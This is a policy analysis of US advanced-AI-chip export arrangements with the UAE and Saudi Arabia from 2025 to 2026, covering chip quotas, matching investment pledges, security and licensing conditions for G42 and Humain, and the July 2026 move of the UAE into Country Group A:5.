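The joint statement on the agreement, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), has four short paragraphs. A U.S. Department of Commerce press release adds details of who will build and run the campus. The White House gave the investment terms in a fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). None of the three documents gives the number of chips. Reporters got that number and several other terms from unnamed people who knew about the talks.

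| Subject | Published in May 2025 | Only reported | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 5 GW, starting with 1 GW; G42 builds it and American companies help operate it | G42 pays for it | Who owns the chips |
| Chips | No number | 500,000 a year through 2027, perhaps 2030 | Which chips count as advanced |
| Users | American cloud companies and approved providers | One-fifth of the chips for G42, the rest for American companies | How an American company gets a share |
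| Matching investment | The UAE backs US data centers at least as large and powerful as its own | One US facility for each Emirati one | Deadlines, and which projects count |
| Wider investment | $1.4 trillion over ten years | Some of the deals predate the pledge | A breakdown |
| Security | Aligned regulations, customer checks, protection against diversion | Likely limits on Chinese equipment and staff | Inspections and penalties |

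### The chip ceiling

Reuters reported that the 500,000 chips a year were part of a preliminary agreement that negotiators could still change (Malay Mail, 2025). At that rate, the UAE would receive 2.5 million chips in five years. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation thought the complete campus could support at most that many Nvidia B200s (The National, 2025).

A limit on the number of chips allows more computing power with each new generation, unlike the Diffusion Rule's quota, which limited total performance. Nvidia's Rubin chip performs more than three times as many 8-bit operations as a GB300. The computing power allowed under the agreement therefore depended heavily on the definition of an advanced chip, which one of Reuters' sources said a working group would settle later.

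*U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reported that G42's fifth of the chips could equal 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal, about four times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the company. That is consistent with 100,000 GB300s a year for three years, which would count as about 1.1 million H100s under the US performance formula.

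The other 400,000 chips a year would go to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, but it isn't clear what counts as going to an American company. Chavez describes Stargate UAE as a site that G42 reportedly owns and funds while OpenAI and others run the AI systems. Just Security raised the possibility that G42 would own the entire cluster and rent most of it to American companies. In that case, G42 would own even the chips counted in the American companies' share.

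### Matching investment and the $1.4 trillion pledge

The White House wording commits the UAE to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. These options differ greatly in cost, since a builder may pay for the whole data center, while an investor can buy a small stake and a lender expects its money back. Reuters' sources described a stricter version that required G42 to build a similar facility in the United States for each one it built at home. In the New York Times version, the duty applied to data centers built for American companies and required only financial support.

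At the reported Stargate UAE cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, the 5 GW of matching capacity under the clause would cost about $150 billion, or 11 percent of the $1.4 trillion. But the clause could require very little new money if earlier commitments count, such as MGX's stake in the American Stargate venture. Abu Dhabi may also help finance data centers that American investors would have built anyway.

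The larger pledge came first, in March 2025. Trump met Sheikh Tahnoon in the Oval Office that month, and Vice President JD Vance and several cabinet members gave a dinner for the Emirati delegation. The White House announced the investment framework three days after the meeting, according to *UAE commits to $1.4 trillion US investment, White House says*, a Reuters report carried by Fidelity. Sheikh Tahnoon had also come to ask for easier access to Nvidia chips, and Hawkins and colleagues report that the pledge helped his case.

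Spread evenly over ten years, $1.4 trillion is $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the UAE's annual economic output. The White House put the country's total stock of direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023. That figure understates how much the UAE can invest, because it leaves out the sovereign funds' large holdings of American shares and bonds, but the pledge is still very large. The White House never explained how the total would be reached. ThisDay's *White House* (2025), which carries another Reuters report, notes that only one of the first deals, an aluminum smelter, appeared to be entirely new. The smelter's $4 billion cost is 0.3 percent of the pledge.

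The UAE also gained as an investor, because the joint statement promised to make investment by Emirati funds in the United States "more efficient". A government committee known as CFIUS reviews foreign purchases of sensitive American companies and can impose conditions or recommend that the president block a deal. Quicker reviews would be valuable to a fund like MGX, which wants stakes in AI companies, even if no chips arrive.

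### What the security promises left out

The UAE promised to align its national security regulations with those of the United States and to help strengthen "know your customer" checks, which data center operators use to find out who is behind an account. The New York Times reported that, in the talks, the Gulf governments also offered guarantees that would let the United States account for where the chips were and how they were used.

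These promises were much vaguer than the standards in the Diffusion Rule. The published terms included no inspection schedule or penalty for a breach, and they didn't cover which foreign companies could use the chips remotely. When Chavez reviewed the Gulf deals in October 2025, Stargate UAE had no assurance agreement like the one between Microsoft and G42. Chavez expected the export licenses to fill the gap by barring Chinese technology and personnel and by requiring usage logs, audits and a right of inspection.

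Putting such conditions in licenses is practical because BIS can enforce them directly. But each license covers one shipment or project, and Chavez warns that a site can expand beyond what officials reviewed. An operator with 100,000 licensed chips might add a few thousand more, then extra cooling, then another building. Each change might comply with the rules, yet no official would have assessed the resulting site. The conditions would also weaken if Washington dropped the license requirement, as it did for approved Emirati organizations in July 2026.

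### Why shipments stalled

A month after the announcement, US officials still hadn't decided what security conditions to set or how to enforce them, according to five people quoted in *US-UAE multi-billion dollar AI data campus deal not finalised*, a Reuters report carried by The New Arab. Some officials doubted that the UAE could keep the technology from American adversaries even if it wanted to. There was no timetable, and the UAE could ask for changes once it saw the conditions.

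G42 faced the most resistance. In July the Wall Street Journal, as summarized by Middle East Eye, reported that the Commerce Department had no plans to approve any chips for the company. The Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, told The National (2025) that senior teams were working "to get chips moving".

By autumn the timing of Emirati investment was also holding up the deal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issues the licenses, insisted that the Emiratis complete their US investments first, according to investingLive (2025), which summarizes another Wall Street Journal report. The delay frustrated Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report* adds that some people privately blamed Lutnick, while others blamed slow commitments from Abu Dhabi.

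Each government had reason to want the other to go first. Washington would lose much of its leverage by shipping the chips before the money arrived. An Emirati fund can't easily withdraw its money from an American data center, and in 2025 it had no guarantee that BIS would approve the chips. The published terms didn't specify whether the chips or the investment would come first. Shipping the chips in small batches, each tied to a stage of investment, would have reduced the risk for both.

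BIS eventually issued licenses in stages. Microsoft, which had its own arrangement with G42 from 2024, received new licenses in September, according to Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reports that in early October BIS approved the first licenses under the May agreement, for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for Oracle and other American customers in the UAE. The approval followed an Emirati commitment to a "reciprocal investment amount" in the United States, according to TechInformed. At the $36,000 per chip implied by Humain's loan, the American companies' full share for one year would cost about $14 billion, so the first licenses probably covered only part of it.

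G42 received no license in that round. The company told Semafor that it had "gold-standard" protection against diversion and could safely own the most advanced chips (*G42 leans on security in US chip talks*). It received its first license in November.

The order of approvals suggests that the two disputes held up different buyers. American companies got their chips soon after the Emiratis made an investment commitment, so the investment dispute was probably their main obstacle. The same commitment didn't help G42 in October, which suggests lasting doubts about the company itself. The working group meant to monitor the deal was due within 30 days of the agreement, but The National (2026) reported its first meeting in April 2026, almost 11 months later.

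### What supporters hoped to gain

Sacks judges the AI race with China by market share. He said in January 2026 that China will have won if the whole world is using Chinese technology in five years, and that the United States will have won if the world is using American chips and models (The National, 2026). A government that builds its public services on Nvidia chips and American cloud software will find it costly to switch. American companies can spend the revenue from these sales on research, while Chinese competitors miss the sales they need to grow. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025) contrasts this strategy of spreading American technology with Cold War nuclear policy, which tried to keep powerful technology from spreading at all.

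Abu Dhabi's location makes it a useful base for this strategy. The Commerce Department counts nearly half the world's population within 3,200 km of the city. A signal can travel that far through optical fiber and back in about 32 milliseconds, although real cable routes are longer. Voice assistants and machines that respond to their surroundings might need such speed, but chatbots don't.

The second hope was to shut out Huawei. "We don't want to create demand for Huawei," Sacks said in July 2025, according to The National (2025). Huawei didn't have enough chips to replace Nvidia in the Gulf, so the threat was weak in the short run. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds that China was so short of AI chips that each one it sent to the Gulf would leave one fewer at home. On that view, a Chinese sale to Abu Dhabi would partly help the United States by slowing China's own AI companies.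 The argument for competing early is stronger over a longer period, because once Huawei has chips to spare, it will find it harder to win a customer that has spent five years on American systems.

Supporters also pointed to the Gulf's energy and capital. J. J. Kardwell, head of the data center company Vultr, told the New York Times that the largest block of power available in the United States that year was about 50 MW, enough for some 25,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, while the Gulf could quickly build for 100,000 or more. This underestimated what a determined American developer could do, since Elon Musk's Colossus site in Tennessee already had 200,000 high-end chips, according to Just Security. But many companies had to wait years for grid connections, and Gulf funds were willing to pay for projects on a scale few private investors could match.

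The energy argument is hard to reconcile with the matching clause. If the United States lacked the power for more data centers, the UAE couldn't quickly build as much capacity there as it was building at home. The two are compatible only if the American data centers are built later or have their own power supply. Sacks has favored the second option, in which AI companies build power plants beside their data centers, while allies such as the UAE take some of the load.

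### Could China use the chips?

China could benefit from chips in Abu Dhabi by smuggling them out or by using them over the internet. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that inspections and location tracking could manage smuggling fairly well. Remote use through shell companies worried her more. Even experienced firms miss such fronts, as TSMC did when it made many AI chips that reached Huawei through one.

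Sacks thinks the fear of diversion is exaggerated. In March 2026 he dismissed the claim that selling a chip to the UAE was like selling it to China (Combs, 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*). He has a good case on smuggling, because large racks in a known building are easy to count and G42 would risk all its future supply by diverting chips for a fairly small payment. But counting racks doesn't show who is using them, and hawks in both parties wanted more proof. A group of Senate Democrats called the Gulf deals a "breathtaking rollback" of export controls, while John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, asked for "verifiable guardrails".

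The main reply to these critics is that American companies would run about 80 percent of the computing power. UAE Perspectives, an Emirati site, argues that the companies' direct involvement protects the chips, and compares the project with the American weapons and civilian nuclear cooperation the UAE already has under strict safeguards. American operators hold the customer records, control the software and answer to US courts. Georgia Adamson of CSIS, who visited one of the Emirati data centers, described robust controls, including a ban on Chinese nationals entering many of the sites.

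This is a good answer for the American companies' share, as long as they check their customers carefully, but it doesn't cover the fifth of the chips that goes to G42. With 100,000 GB300s, one year's allotment, G42 could repeat Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 in under five days. The security of G42's share depends on its own conduct and on whatever conditions BIS puts in the licenses.

### Model weights and the host's hold over American companies

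Running a model in Abu Dhabi requires loading its weights onto chips there, which creates a risk of theft separate from chip smuggling. A thief needs thousands of chips to build a useful cluster but only one copy of the weights, and a model the size of Llama 3.1 fits on an ordinary disk drive. The loss of the weights would also be permanent. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump’s Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift* argues that American hardware and software are easier for adversaries to acquire in a foreign data center, even if the host does its best to protect them.

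Having American companies operate the systems reduces this danger because OpenAI can control who has access to its own, but G42 builds the data halls that house them. A developer can also keep its newest model in the United States and serve an older one from the Gulf, though the May terms didn't require this. BIS had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule's control on weights that same week, so companies could largely decide for themselves unless a license required otherwise.

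The UAE could also gain leverage over American companies with chips there. Just Security considers the possibility that a Gulf state would try to seize the chips. The UAE seems more likely to use less drastic measures, such as delaying a permit, raising the price of electricity or threatening to cut it off. A company that served a small part of its customers from Abu Dhabi could serve them from elsewhere, but one with a third of its chips there would find it hard to refuse the government's requests. The published terms of the May agreement included nothing like the Diffusion Rule's 7 percent limit to prevent this.

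Emirati money could give Abu Dhabi similar influence. Chavez argues that Gulf finance may draw American AI companies toward Emirati and Saudi priorities, and that they might compromise on human rights to keep their funding and market access. Critics of offshoring might welcome the matching clause, but it worsens this problem by giving the UAE a larger stake in data centers on American soil. But the clause also reduces the risk of a cutoff, because a company with equal capacity at home could move its work there.

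Some of the opposition came from Trump's own side, where officials accused Sacks and Krishnan of negotiating terms that their colleagues didn't support. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment asked why the United States would "offshore the infrastructure" of a key technology. Each data center abroad means fewer construction jobs and less tax revenue at home. Just Security adds that if companies can build in the Gulf, they will push less for faster permits and better grids in the United States. The matching clause was the administration's best answer to these concerns, which helps explain why Lutnick insisted on it.

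*Silicon Sandstorms*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, raises the possibility that the Gulf governments themselves could use the chips for surveillance or repression. The Diffusion Rule's standards for validated companies had banned such uses, but the published May terms don't mention them. RUSI also expects resentment among European and Asian allies that had accepted American restrictions and then saw Gulf states get the best chips with few conditions.

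The Trump family's business interests made it harder for the administration to persuade Congress that it had judged the agreement's security risks on their merits. Just Security reports that before G42 got its first license, Sheikh Tahnoon paid about $500 million for a share of a cryptocurrency venture started by relatives of Trump and of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. G42's chief executive and general counsel then joined the venture's board, according to the report by Senate Banking Committee Democrats. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. The timing alone doesn't show that G42 got the chips because of the payment, and Humain received the same number on the same day.

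These risks depend heavily on scale. Tens of thousands of chips under American management would give the UAE little power over OpenAI or Microsoft, and the United States could tighten the terms for the next batch. Over a million chips on one campus would give the UAE much more power, and the May agreement set that larger goal before the two sides had settled the safeguards.

Lawfare accepts the sales but argues that Washington should have asked for more. It suggests limits on Chinese investments and Gulf funding for American cloud companies to expand in poorer countries, where China spends more public money on AI infrastructure. The model is Microsoft and G42's project in Kenya. Emirati capital would help American companies build where they hesitate to build alone, but the arrangement would also extend G42's reach into those markets.

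### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the US launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply chains behind AI. It covers computing, semiconductors, critical minerals and energy, according to Gulf News' *Pax Silica* (2026). Its early members included Japan, South Korea, Israel, Britain and Australia. The UAE signed its declaration on 14 January 2026, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026). Qatar joined the same month.

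The coalition gave the UAE a role beyond buying chips. At the signing, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said the century "runs on compute and the minerals that feed it", according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council. The UAE has money for mines and processing plants, and the May 2025 deals already included a project to produce gallium, a metal used in semiconductors and defense equipment. China supplies nearly all the world's gallium and has restricted exports of it. The two governments also discussed investing together in minerals projects in other countries, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on the Eleventh U.S.-UAE Economic Policy Dialogue*.

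According to the UAE Embassy, G42, Core42 and MGX attended the coalition's second summit, where 35 nations signed a broader statement on AI. Taking part is a weak sign of special trust because so many governments were involved. Signing the Pax Silica declaration also does not change a country's place in the export rules. Qatar signed in the same month as the UAE, but in December 2026 its buyers still needed a license for every shipment of advanced AI chips.

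## The licenses of November 2025 and Saudi Arabia's position since

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each. Most earlier Gulf licenses had gone to American companies, but these let two state-backed companies own the chips. G42 stopped needing such licenses in July 2026, when the US exempted approved organizations in the UAE. Humain still needs them, and by late 2026 it had installed only a small part of what it had announced.

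### Microsoft's licenses of September 2025

Microsoft had received new UAE licenses two months before G42. Microsoft said they let it ship the equivalent of 60,400 A100s in the form of GB300s, almost three times what it had accumulated in the country under President Biden. The number sounds larger than it is, because a GB300 counts for 12 A100s by the US performance formula:

60,400 ÷ 12 ≈ 5,000 GB300s

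If Microsoft compared the chips' 16-bit speeds instead, the total would be about 7,500. Either way, G42's authorization two months later was at least four times as large.

Microsoft was close to running out of computing capacity in the UAE when the approval came, its president, Brad Smith, told Semafor (*Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*). He expected other American cloud companies to follow now that Microsoft had shown it could meet the security requirements. Microsoft described its new safeguards as "updated and stringent" but did not publish them. It plans to spend $7.9 billion in the UAE from 2026 to 2029, including $5.5 billion on data centers and equipment.

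### What G42 and Humain had to accept

The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but didn't list them. It said BIS would monitor compliance and was "engaging with the companies" about the requirements, so some details may still have been under discussion. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, nevertheless announced that the company had received "full export control approvals", according to Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*.

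G42 has said more than Humain about how it would comply. It would operate its chips under a framework called the Regulated Technology Environment, which it says it developed under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* lists monitoring, cryptographic tracking and geolocation verification as technical controls. G42 planned to build them into its data centers to create a "common operating picture", a continuous view of how the chips were being used.

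Such systems usually begin by confirming a chip's identity. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. A checking server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server compares the signature with the manufacturer's records. A fake or substituted chip can't produce the right signature.

The server can also estimate the chip's location by timing the reply. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from less than 100 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, almost 6,000 km from Abu Dhabi, would need at least about 59 milliseconds to reply. A slow reply is weaker evidence of location, since a busy network can delay the reply from a chip that hasn't moved.

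These checks would help against smuggling, but they can't identify a remote customer hiding behind a front company. To do that, G42 would have to investigate the company's owners or notice something suspicious in its usage records. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who also led Pax Silica, said the framework could be "unprecedented" and give American policymakers confidence about access to the clusters. That confidence would depend on how much of the raw data US officials can see, because G42 would otherwise be reporting on its own customers.

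The Emirati licenses restricted Chinese customers' remote access, according to Just Security, but those limits lapsed for recipients that no longer needed a license after July 2026.

*Buying a brain*, an article in the Saudi-owned magazine Al Majalla, gives the most detailed account of the conditions for Saudi Arabia. It reports that the US banned Chinese equipment from the data centers, wanted the chips used only for purposes approved in advance, and discussed ways to supervise their operation. Humain had to submit a plan for deploying the chips. The talks also covered storage, access levels and the network the chips would connect to. Saudi negotiators accepted safeguards but rejected anything they thought would compromise the country's technological sovereignty.

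Parts of this account seem to conflict with other evidence. Al Majalla reports nearly 18,000 chips, about half the official figure. It may have confused the authorization with Humain's first planned GB300 cluster, which was to have 18,000. It also describes American companies managing the Gulf data centers, but Humain now sells computing from Nvidia chips in its own cloud. The ban on Chinese equipment is easier to believe because it matches what Washington had demanded of G42.

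Outsiders don't know how often the companies must report, whether US officials can inspect the sites, what happens after a breach, or how BIS converts other chips into GB300 equivalents. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argued in January 2026 that BIS should publish the requirements and a standard timetable for deliveries so that chipmakers and data center operators could plan. Publishing the exact monitoring methods could help someone evade them, but that is a poor reason to keep the inspection schedule or the basic rules on customers secret. Congress and competing buyers can't currently tell whether G42 and Humain accepted the same terms.

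### The US–Saudi AI partnership

The licenses came during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington. The two governments signed a memorandum on AI on 18 November, and the next day their foreign ministers signed the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. The partnership covers advanced semiconductors, AI applications, infrastructure, national capabilities and investment, according to the State Department, as quoted in MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025).

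AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, warned that the lofty language could make the visit look as if it had produced only agreements to reach later agreements. The licenses are the best evidence that it produced more than that. However, BIS could have issued them without the partnership, and nothing published about the partnership promised more licenses.

In exchange, Saudi Arabia raised its pledge of investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The new pledge is about as large as the total assets of the Public Investment Fund, which has put most of its money into Saudi projects. The fact sheet gives no deadline or breakdown, and it includes no equivalent of the UAE's promise to finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as those it builds at home.

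It is hard to say how much of the pledge was made in return for chips. The same visit produced a defense agreement, a sale of nearly 300 tanks, approval of future F-35 deliveries and progress on civilian nuclear cooperation. The crown prince therefore had several reasons to make a large pledge, and a delay in chip licenses alone would probably not lead him to withdraw it.

### A plan for 600,000 chips

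On the day of the approvals, HUMAIN (2025) announced that it would deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, some 17 times its new allowance. The comparison exaggerates the shortage, because some of those chips were for data centers in the United States and wouldn't need export licenses. One of those data centers is a campus that Humain planned with the American company Global AI. Humain didn't say how it would divide the chips between Saudi Arabia and the United States.

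Two projects account for much of the Saudi portion. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, would install and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in a new "AI Zone" in Riyadh. Elon Musk's xAI would develop a data center of at least 500 MW with Humain, to train its Grok models and serve users. At 2 to 3.1 kW per chip, 500 MW would power roughly 160,000 to 250,000 chips. Together, the two projects would need about ten times as many chips as Humain could buy under its authorization.

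Humain wouldn't necessarily have to buy the chips itself. The 35,000 limit applied only to Humain's purchases, not to the whole country, so AWS and xAI could get their own licenses for Saudi Arabia, as Microsoft did for the UAE. Washington has generally been more willing to approve American companies.

The xAI project shows that waiting for licenses can hold up a deal even when the partner is American. The New York Times reported that doubts over Saudi access to advanced chips had delayed the agreement, according to Capital Brief's *Musk’s xAI to build 500MW data centre in Saudi data with Nvidia*. The companies announced a framework agreement, according to Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*, and there has been little public sign of progress since.

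Humain also spread its orders among several chip designers. AMD (2025) announced a joint venture with Humain and Cisco that would start with 100 MW in 2026 and reach up to 1 GW by 2030. Qualcomm had agreed the month before to supply chips for 200 MW.

### What had arrived by late 2026

Humain received its first shipment of new Nvidia chips at the end of December 2025, less than six weeks after the approval. Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025) cites a LinkedIn post by Amin, who didn't say how many chips arrived. Just Security reports that Humain executives also gave few specifics about the company's plans on a Saudi podcast in May 2026, which drew some mockery online.

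The clearest evidence of working hardware came at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh that opened on 31 August 2026. AMD (2026) announced that a system of its MI355X chips was serving Humain's customers. Middle East AI News reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, called the system the company's largest inference cluster outside the United States, and that Amin expected to deploy 13,000 AMD chips during the year. At a little over 2 kW each, 13,000 chips would use about 30 MW, well short of the 100 MW the joint venture had planned for 2026.

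At LEAP, Humain also launched a cloud service that runs on Nvidia's B300 chips. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce was already using it for inspections, fraud detection and business registration. Humain said customers were using more than 90 percent of the cluster, which Middle East AI News takes as a sign that demand exceeds capacity. This is weak evidence of demand for a program measured in gigawatts, because a government can fill a small cluster with its own work, and Humain planned only about 35 MW for this service by mid-2027.

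The 84 MW Nvidia expansion of October 2026 seems to include most of that 35 MW. Its 14 MW of B300s and the 20 MW of Vera Rubin chips meant for Humain's cloud total 34 MW. The other 50 MW is for the unnamed American customer. EconoTimes reports targets of June 2027 for the customer's chips and July or August for the cloud's, both subject to final agreements.

| Project | Announced size | Position by late 2026 |
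|---|---|---|
| First Nvidia cluster | 18,000 GB300s | First shipment of Nvidia chips in December 2025, size unpublished |
| AMD and Cisco | 100 MW in 2026, 1 GW by 2030 | Running; 13,000 chips planned for 2026 |
| AWS "AI Zone" | Up to 150,000 Nvidia chips | Partnership announced |
| xAI | At least 500 MW | Framework agreement |
| Nvidia expansion | 84 MW, about 27,000 chips | First phase due in late 2026, second in mid-2027 |

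### Has Humain needed another license?

There are no public reports of a new Saudi license after November 2025. BIS could have issued one without public notice, since US law generally keeps license applications confidential, and the Commerce Department publicized the first approval partly to mark the crown prince's visit. AMD didn't explain in its announcement how its chips were licensed. They may have counted toward the 35,000, since the authorization covered GB300s or their equivalent, or AMD may have had a separate license.

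A rough calculation suggests that Humain could have managed so far without another one. It assumes that BIS counts equivalents with its usual performance formula. An MI355X then counts for about one GB300, a B300 for 0.9 and a Vera Rubin chip for at least 2.3:

| Chips | Number | In GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X, planned for 2026 | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| Nvidia B300, from late 2026 | 6,000 | 5,400 |
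| Vera Rubin for Humain's cloud, 2027 | 6,000 | 13,600 |
| Vera Rubin for the American customer, 2027 | 15,000 | 34,000 |
| Total | 40,000 | 66,000 |

Humain's own chips, in the first three rows, come to 32,000 GB300s, just within the limit. The American customer's chips would almost use up a second allowance of the same size, so that customer or Humain would probably have to apply for another license. The calculation leaves out any GB300s that arrived in December 2025. If Humain also received the full 18,000 it had planned for its first cluster, its own purchases alone would exceed the limit.

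The authorization may have been enough for 2026 only because Humain was building slowly. The next phase with AMD and Cisco, up to 250 MW beginning in 2027, could require 80,000 chips at 3.1 kW each. Humain can't build that under the 2025 approval, however BIS counts the chips, so it will need another decision from Washington within about a year.

### Aramco becomes a co-owner

Saudi Aramco completed its purchase of 49 percent of Humain around the start of November 2026, a year after the companies announced the plan. The Public Investment Fund keeps 51 percent. The deal involves about $2.6 billion in cash contributions during 2026, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). Aramco is also handing over some of its AI and digital businesses.

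Humain gains a large customer in Aramco, as well as money. Aramco's oil fields, refineries and pipelines produce enormous amounts of data, and the company expects to use Humain's infrastructure for AI across its operations. This should make Humain less dependent on foreign tenants, though industrial software of this kind usually needs far fewer chips than training a leading AI model.

The purchase doesn't make Humain look more independent to BIS, because the Saudi state and its sovereign fund own nearly all of Aramco. G42's owners have reportedly promised to turn it into a company with mostly American investors, while Humain has moved in the opposite direction. An American licensing officer might also ask about Aramco's Chinese connections. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that Aramco's venture capital fund had invested in Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer that BIS put on the Entity List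 in January 2025. The small investment doesn't give Zhipu access to Humain's chips, but similar Chinese holdings caused G42 years of trouble in Washington.

Humain is also securing debt more slowly than the headlines suggested. In January 2026 it signed a non-binding framework with the state's National Infrastructure Fund for up to 4.5 billion riyals ($1.2 billion). The two loans they signed in November firmly committed just over half of that amount, according to Nexithon Technologies.

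### What Saudi Arabia lacks outside Country Group A:5

The partnership left Saudi Arabia in Country Group D:4 of the export rules, so shipments of advanced AI chips there still need a license. An approved Emirati company can order chips when its building is ready, but a Saudi one has to sign a purchase order, wait for BIS approval and accept whatever conditions come with it. If its plans change, it may need permission again.

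The difference also affects American companies. Amazon and xAI are among those that no longer need licenses for AI chips in the UAE (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Both have also announced large projects with Humain. If xAI wanted 500 MW in the Gulf quickly, it could install the chips in Abu Dhabi without BIS approval but would need that approval in Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia could try to compensate with cheaper power, more land or better finance, but the uncertainty also has a cost, because a bank lending against a future data center has to consider that the chips may come late or not at all.

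Saudi Arabia would only have to join A:6, where Israel is, to lift the country-based requirement for AI chips. Joining A:5, the higher group, would also make it easier to buy other dual-use goods. The UAE's promotion covered some military items and energy equipment as well as computing.

Just Security expects Saudi Arabia, Israel and the other Gulf states to seek the same treatment as the UAE, and doubts that Washington can keep favoring the UAE over them. The Saudis have the money and military importance to make a case. But the US had reasons for treating the UAE differently, including G42's earlier removal of Huawei equipment and the UAE's support in the war with Iran. Huawei also has a cloud business in Saudi Arabia, and the reported ban on Chinese equipment in Humain's data centers doesn't cover the rest of the economy.

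Individual licenses preserve Washington's leverage over each new batch of chips for Saudi Arabia. The downside of this policy would grow if Humain had finished buildings but no chips to put in them, which hadn't happened by late 2026.

### Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman

The four smaller Gulf states face the same license requirement as Saudi Arabia, and none has announced an authorization like Humain's. Their companies can apply for licenses to buy chips, use American cloud companies' local data centers, or rent computing power abroad.

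Qatar has gone furthest with the first approach. In June 2024 Ooredoo, Qatar's state-controlled telecommunications company, agreed to put Nvidia chips in its data centers in Qatar, Kuwait, Oman and three countries outside the Gulf. The companies didn't disclose how many chips. In December 2025 Qatar's sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company, Qai, which announced a $20 billion infrastructure venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield. A venture of that size would need far more chips than Ooredoo's data centers, and would probably require the same kind of negotiation that Humain went through.

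American cloud companies provide most of the other local capacity. Microsoft and Google both have data centers in Qatar, and Microsoft announced plans in 2025 for a group of AI-focused data centers in Kuwait. Amazon has operated in Bahrain since 2019 and has a smaller site in Muscat, Oman, linked to the Bahrain network. The American companies apply for the chip licenses, own the chips and control who uses them, so a hospital in Kuwait that rents time on them doesn't need its own license.

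A local cloud data center may not have the best AI chips. Most of its machines may be ordinary servers for storage, websites and databases. When a customer in Doha sends a question to an advanced model, the provider may process it in Europe or the United States. To serve a ministry or bank whose data must stay in Qatar, the provider would need a license and enough local demand to justify installing the chips there.

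The Iranian attacks on Amazon's data centers in Bahrain showed the risk of relying heavily on one provider's sites. Customers with backups elsewhere could move their work, but those that had to keep data in Bahrain had fewer options.

Kuwait has the money for a larger program, but Just Security reports that its sovereign wealth fund invests heavily in data infrastructure overseas, while AI ventures at home have struggled. The overseas investments can earn a return from the AI boom without a chip license, but they don't by themselves give Kuwaiti companies any computing power.

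The smaller states can also rent computing power from the UAE, where approved operators can now install as many American chips as they can obtain and sell remote access to neighbors. For Oman or Kuwait, this may be the easiest way to get large amounts of computing nearby. Qatar has more reason to hesitate, because the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain cut trade and transport links with it from 2017 to 2021.

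## The July 2026 rule: license-free chips for named recipients in the UAE

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into the export-control group it uses for close American allies. The UAE government, G42, G42's subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies can now receive AI chips there without a license, and BIS has published no limit on how many. Other companies in the country still need a license. The approval for G42 and Core42 ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it, and both are supposed to become US companies by then. Critics say Washington gave up its security conditions for very little, and some suspect that Emirati investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company influenced the decision.

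### A better country group, with an exception for chips

The rule, published in the Federal Register on 14 July, moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5. Leaving D:4 would normally have ended the license requirement for AI chips for almost every buyer there. To prevent this, BIS added the UAE by name to the destinations that need a license for the somewhat weaker chips in category 3A090.b. For the most powerful chips, in 3A090.a, it used the worldwide requirement left over from the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS was not enforcing that requirement for most countries but announced that it would keep enforcing it for the UAE.

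A shipment needs no license if the "ultimate consignee" and every "end user" are on a list of approved recipients. The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that finally receives the goods, and an end user is a party that receives and uses them.

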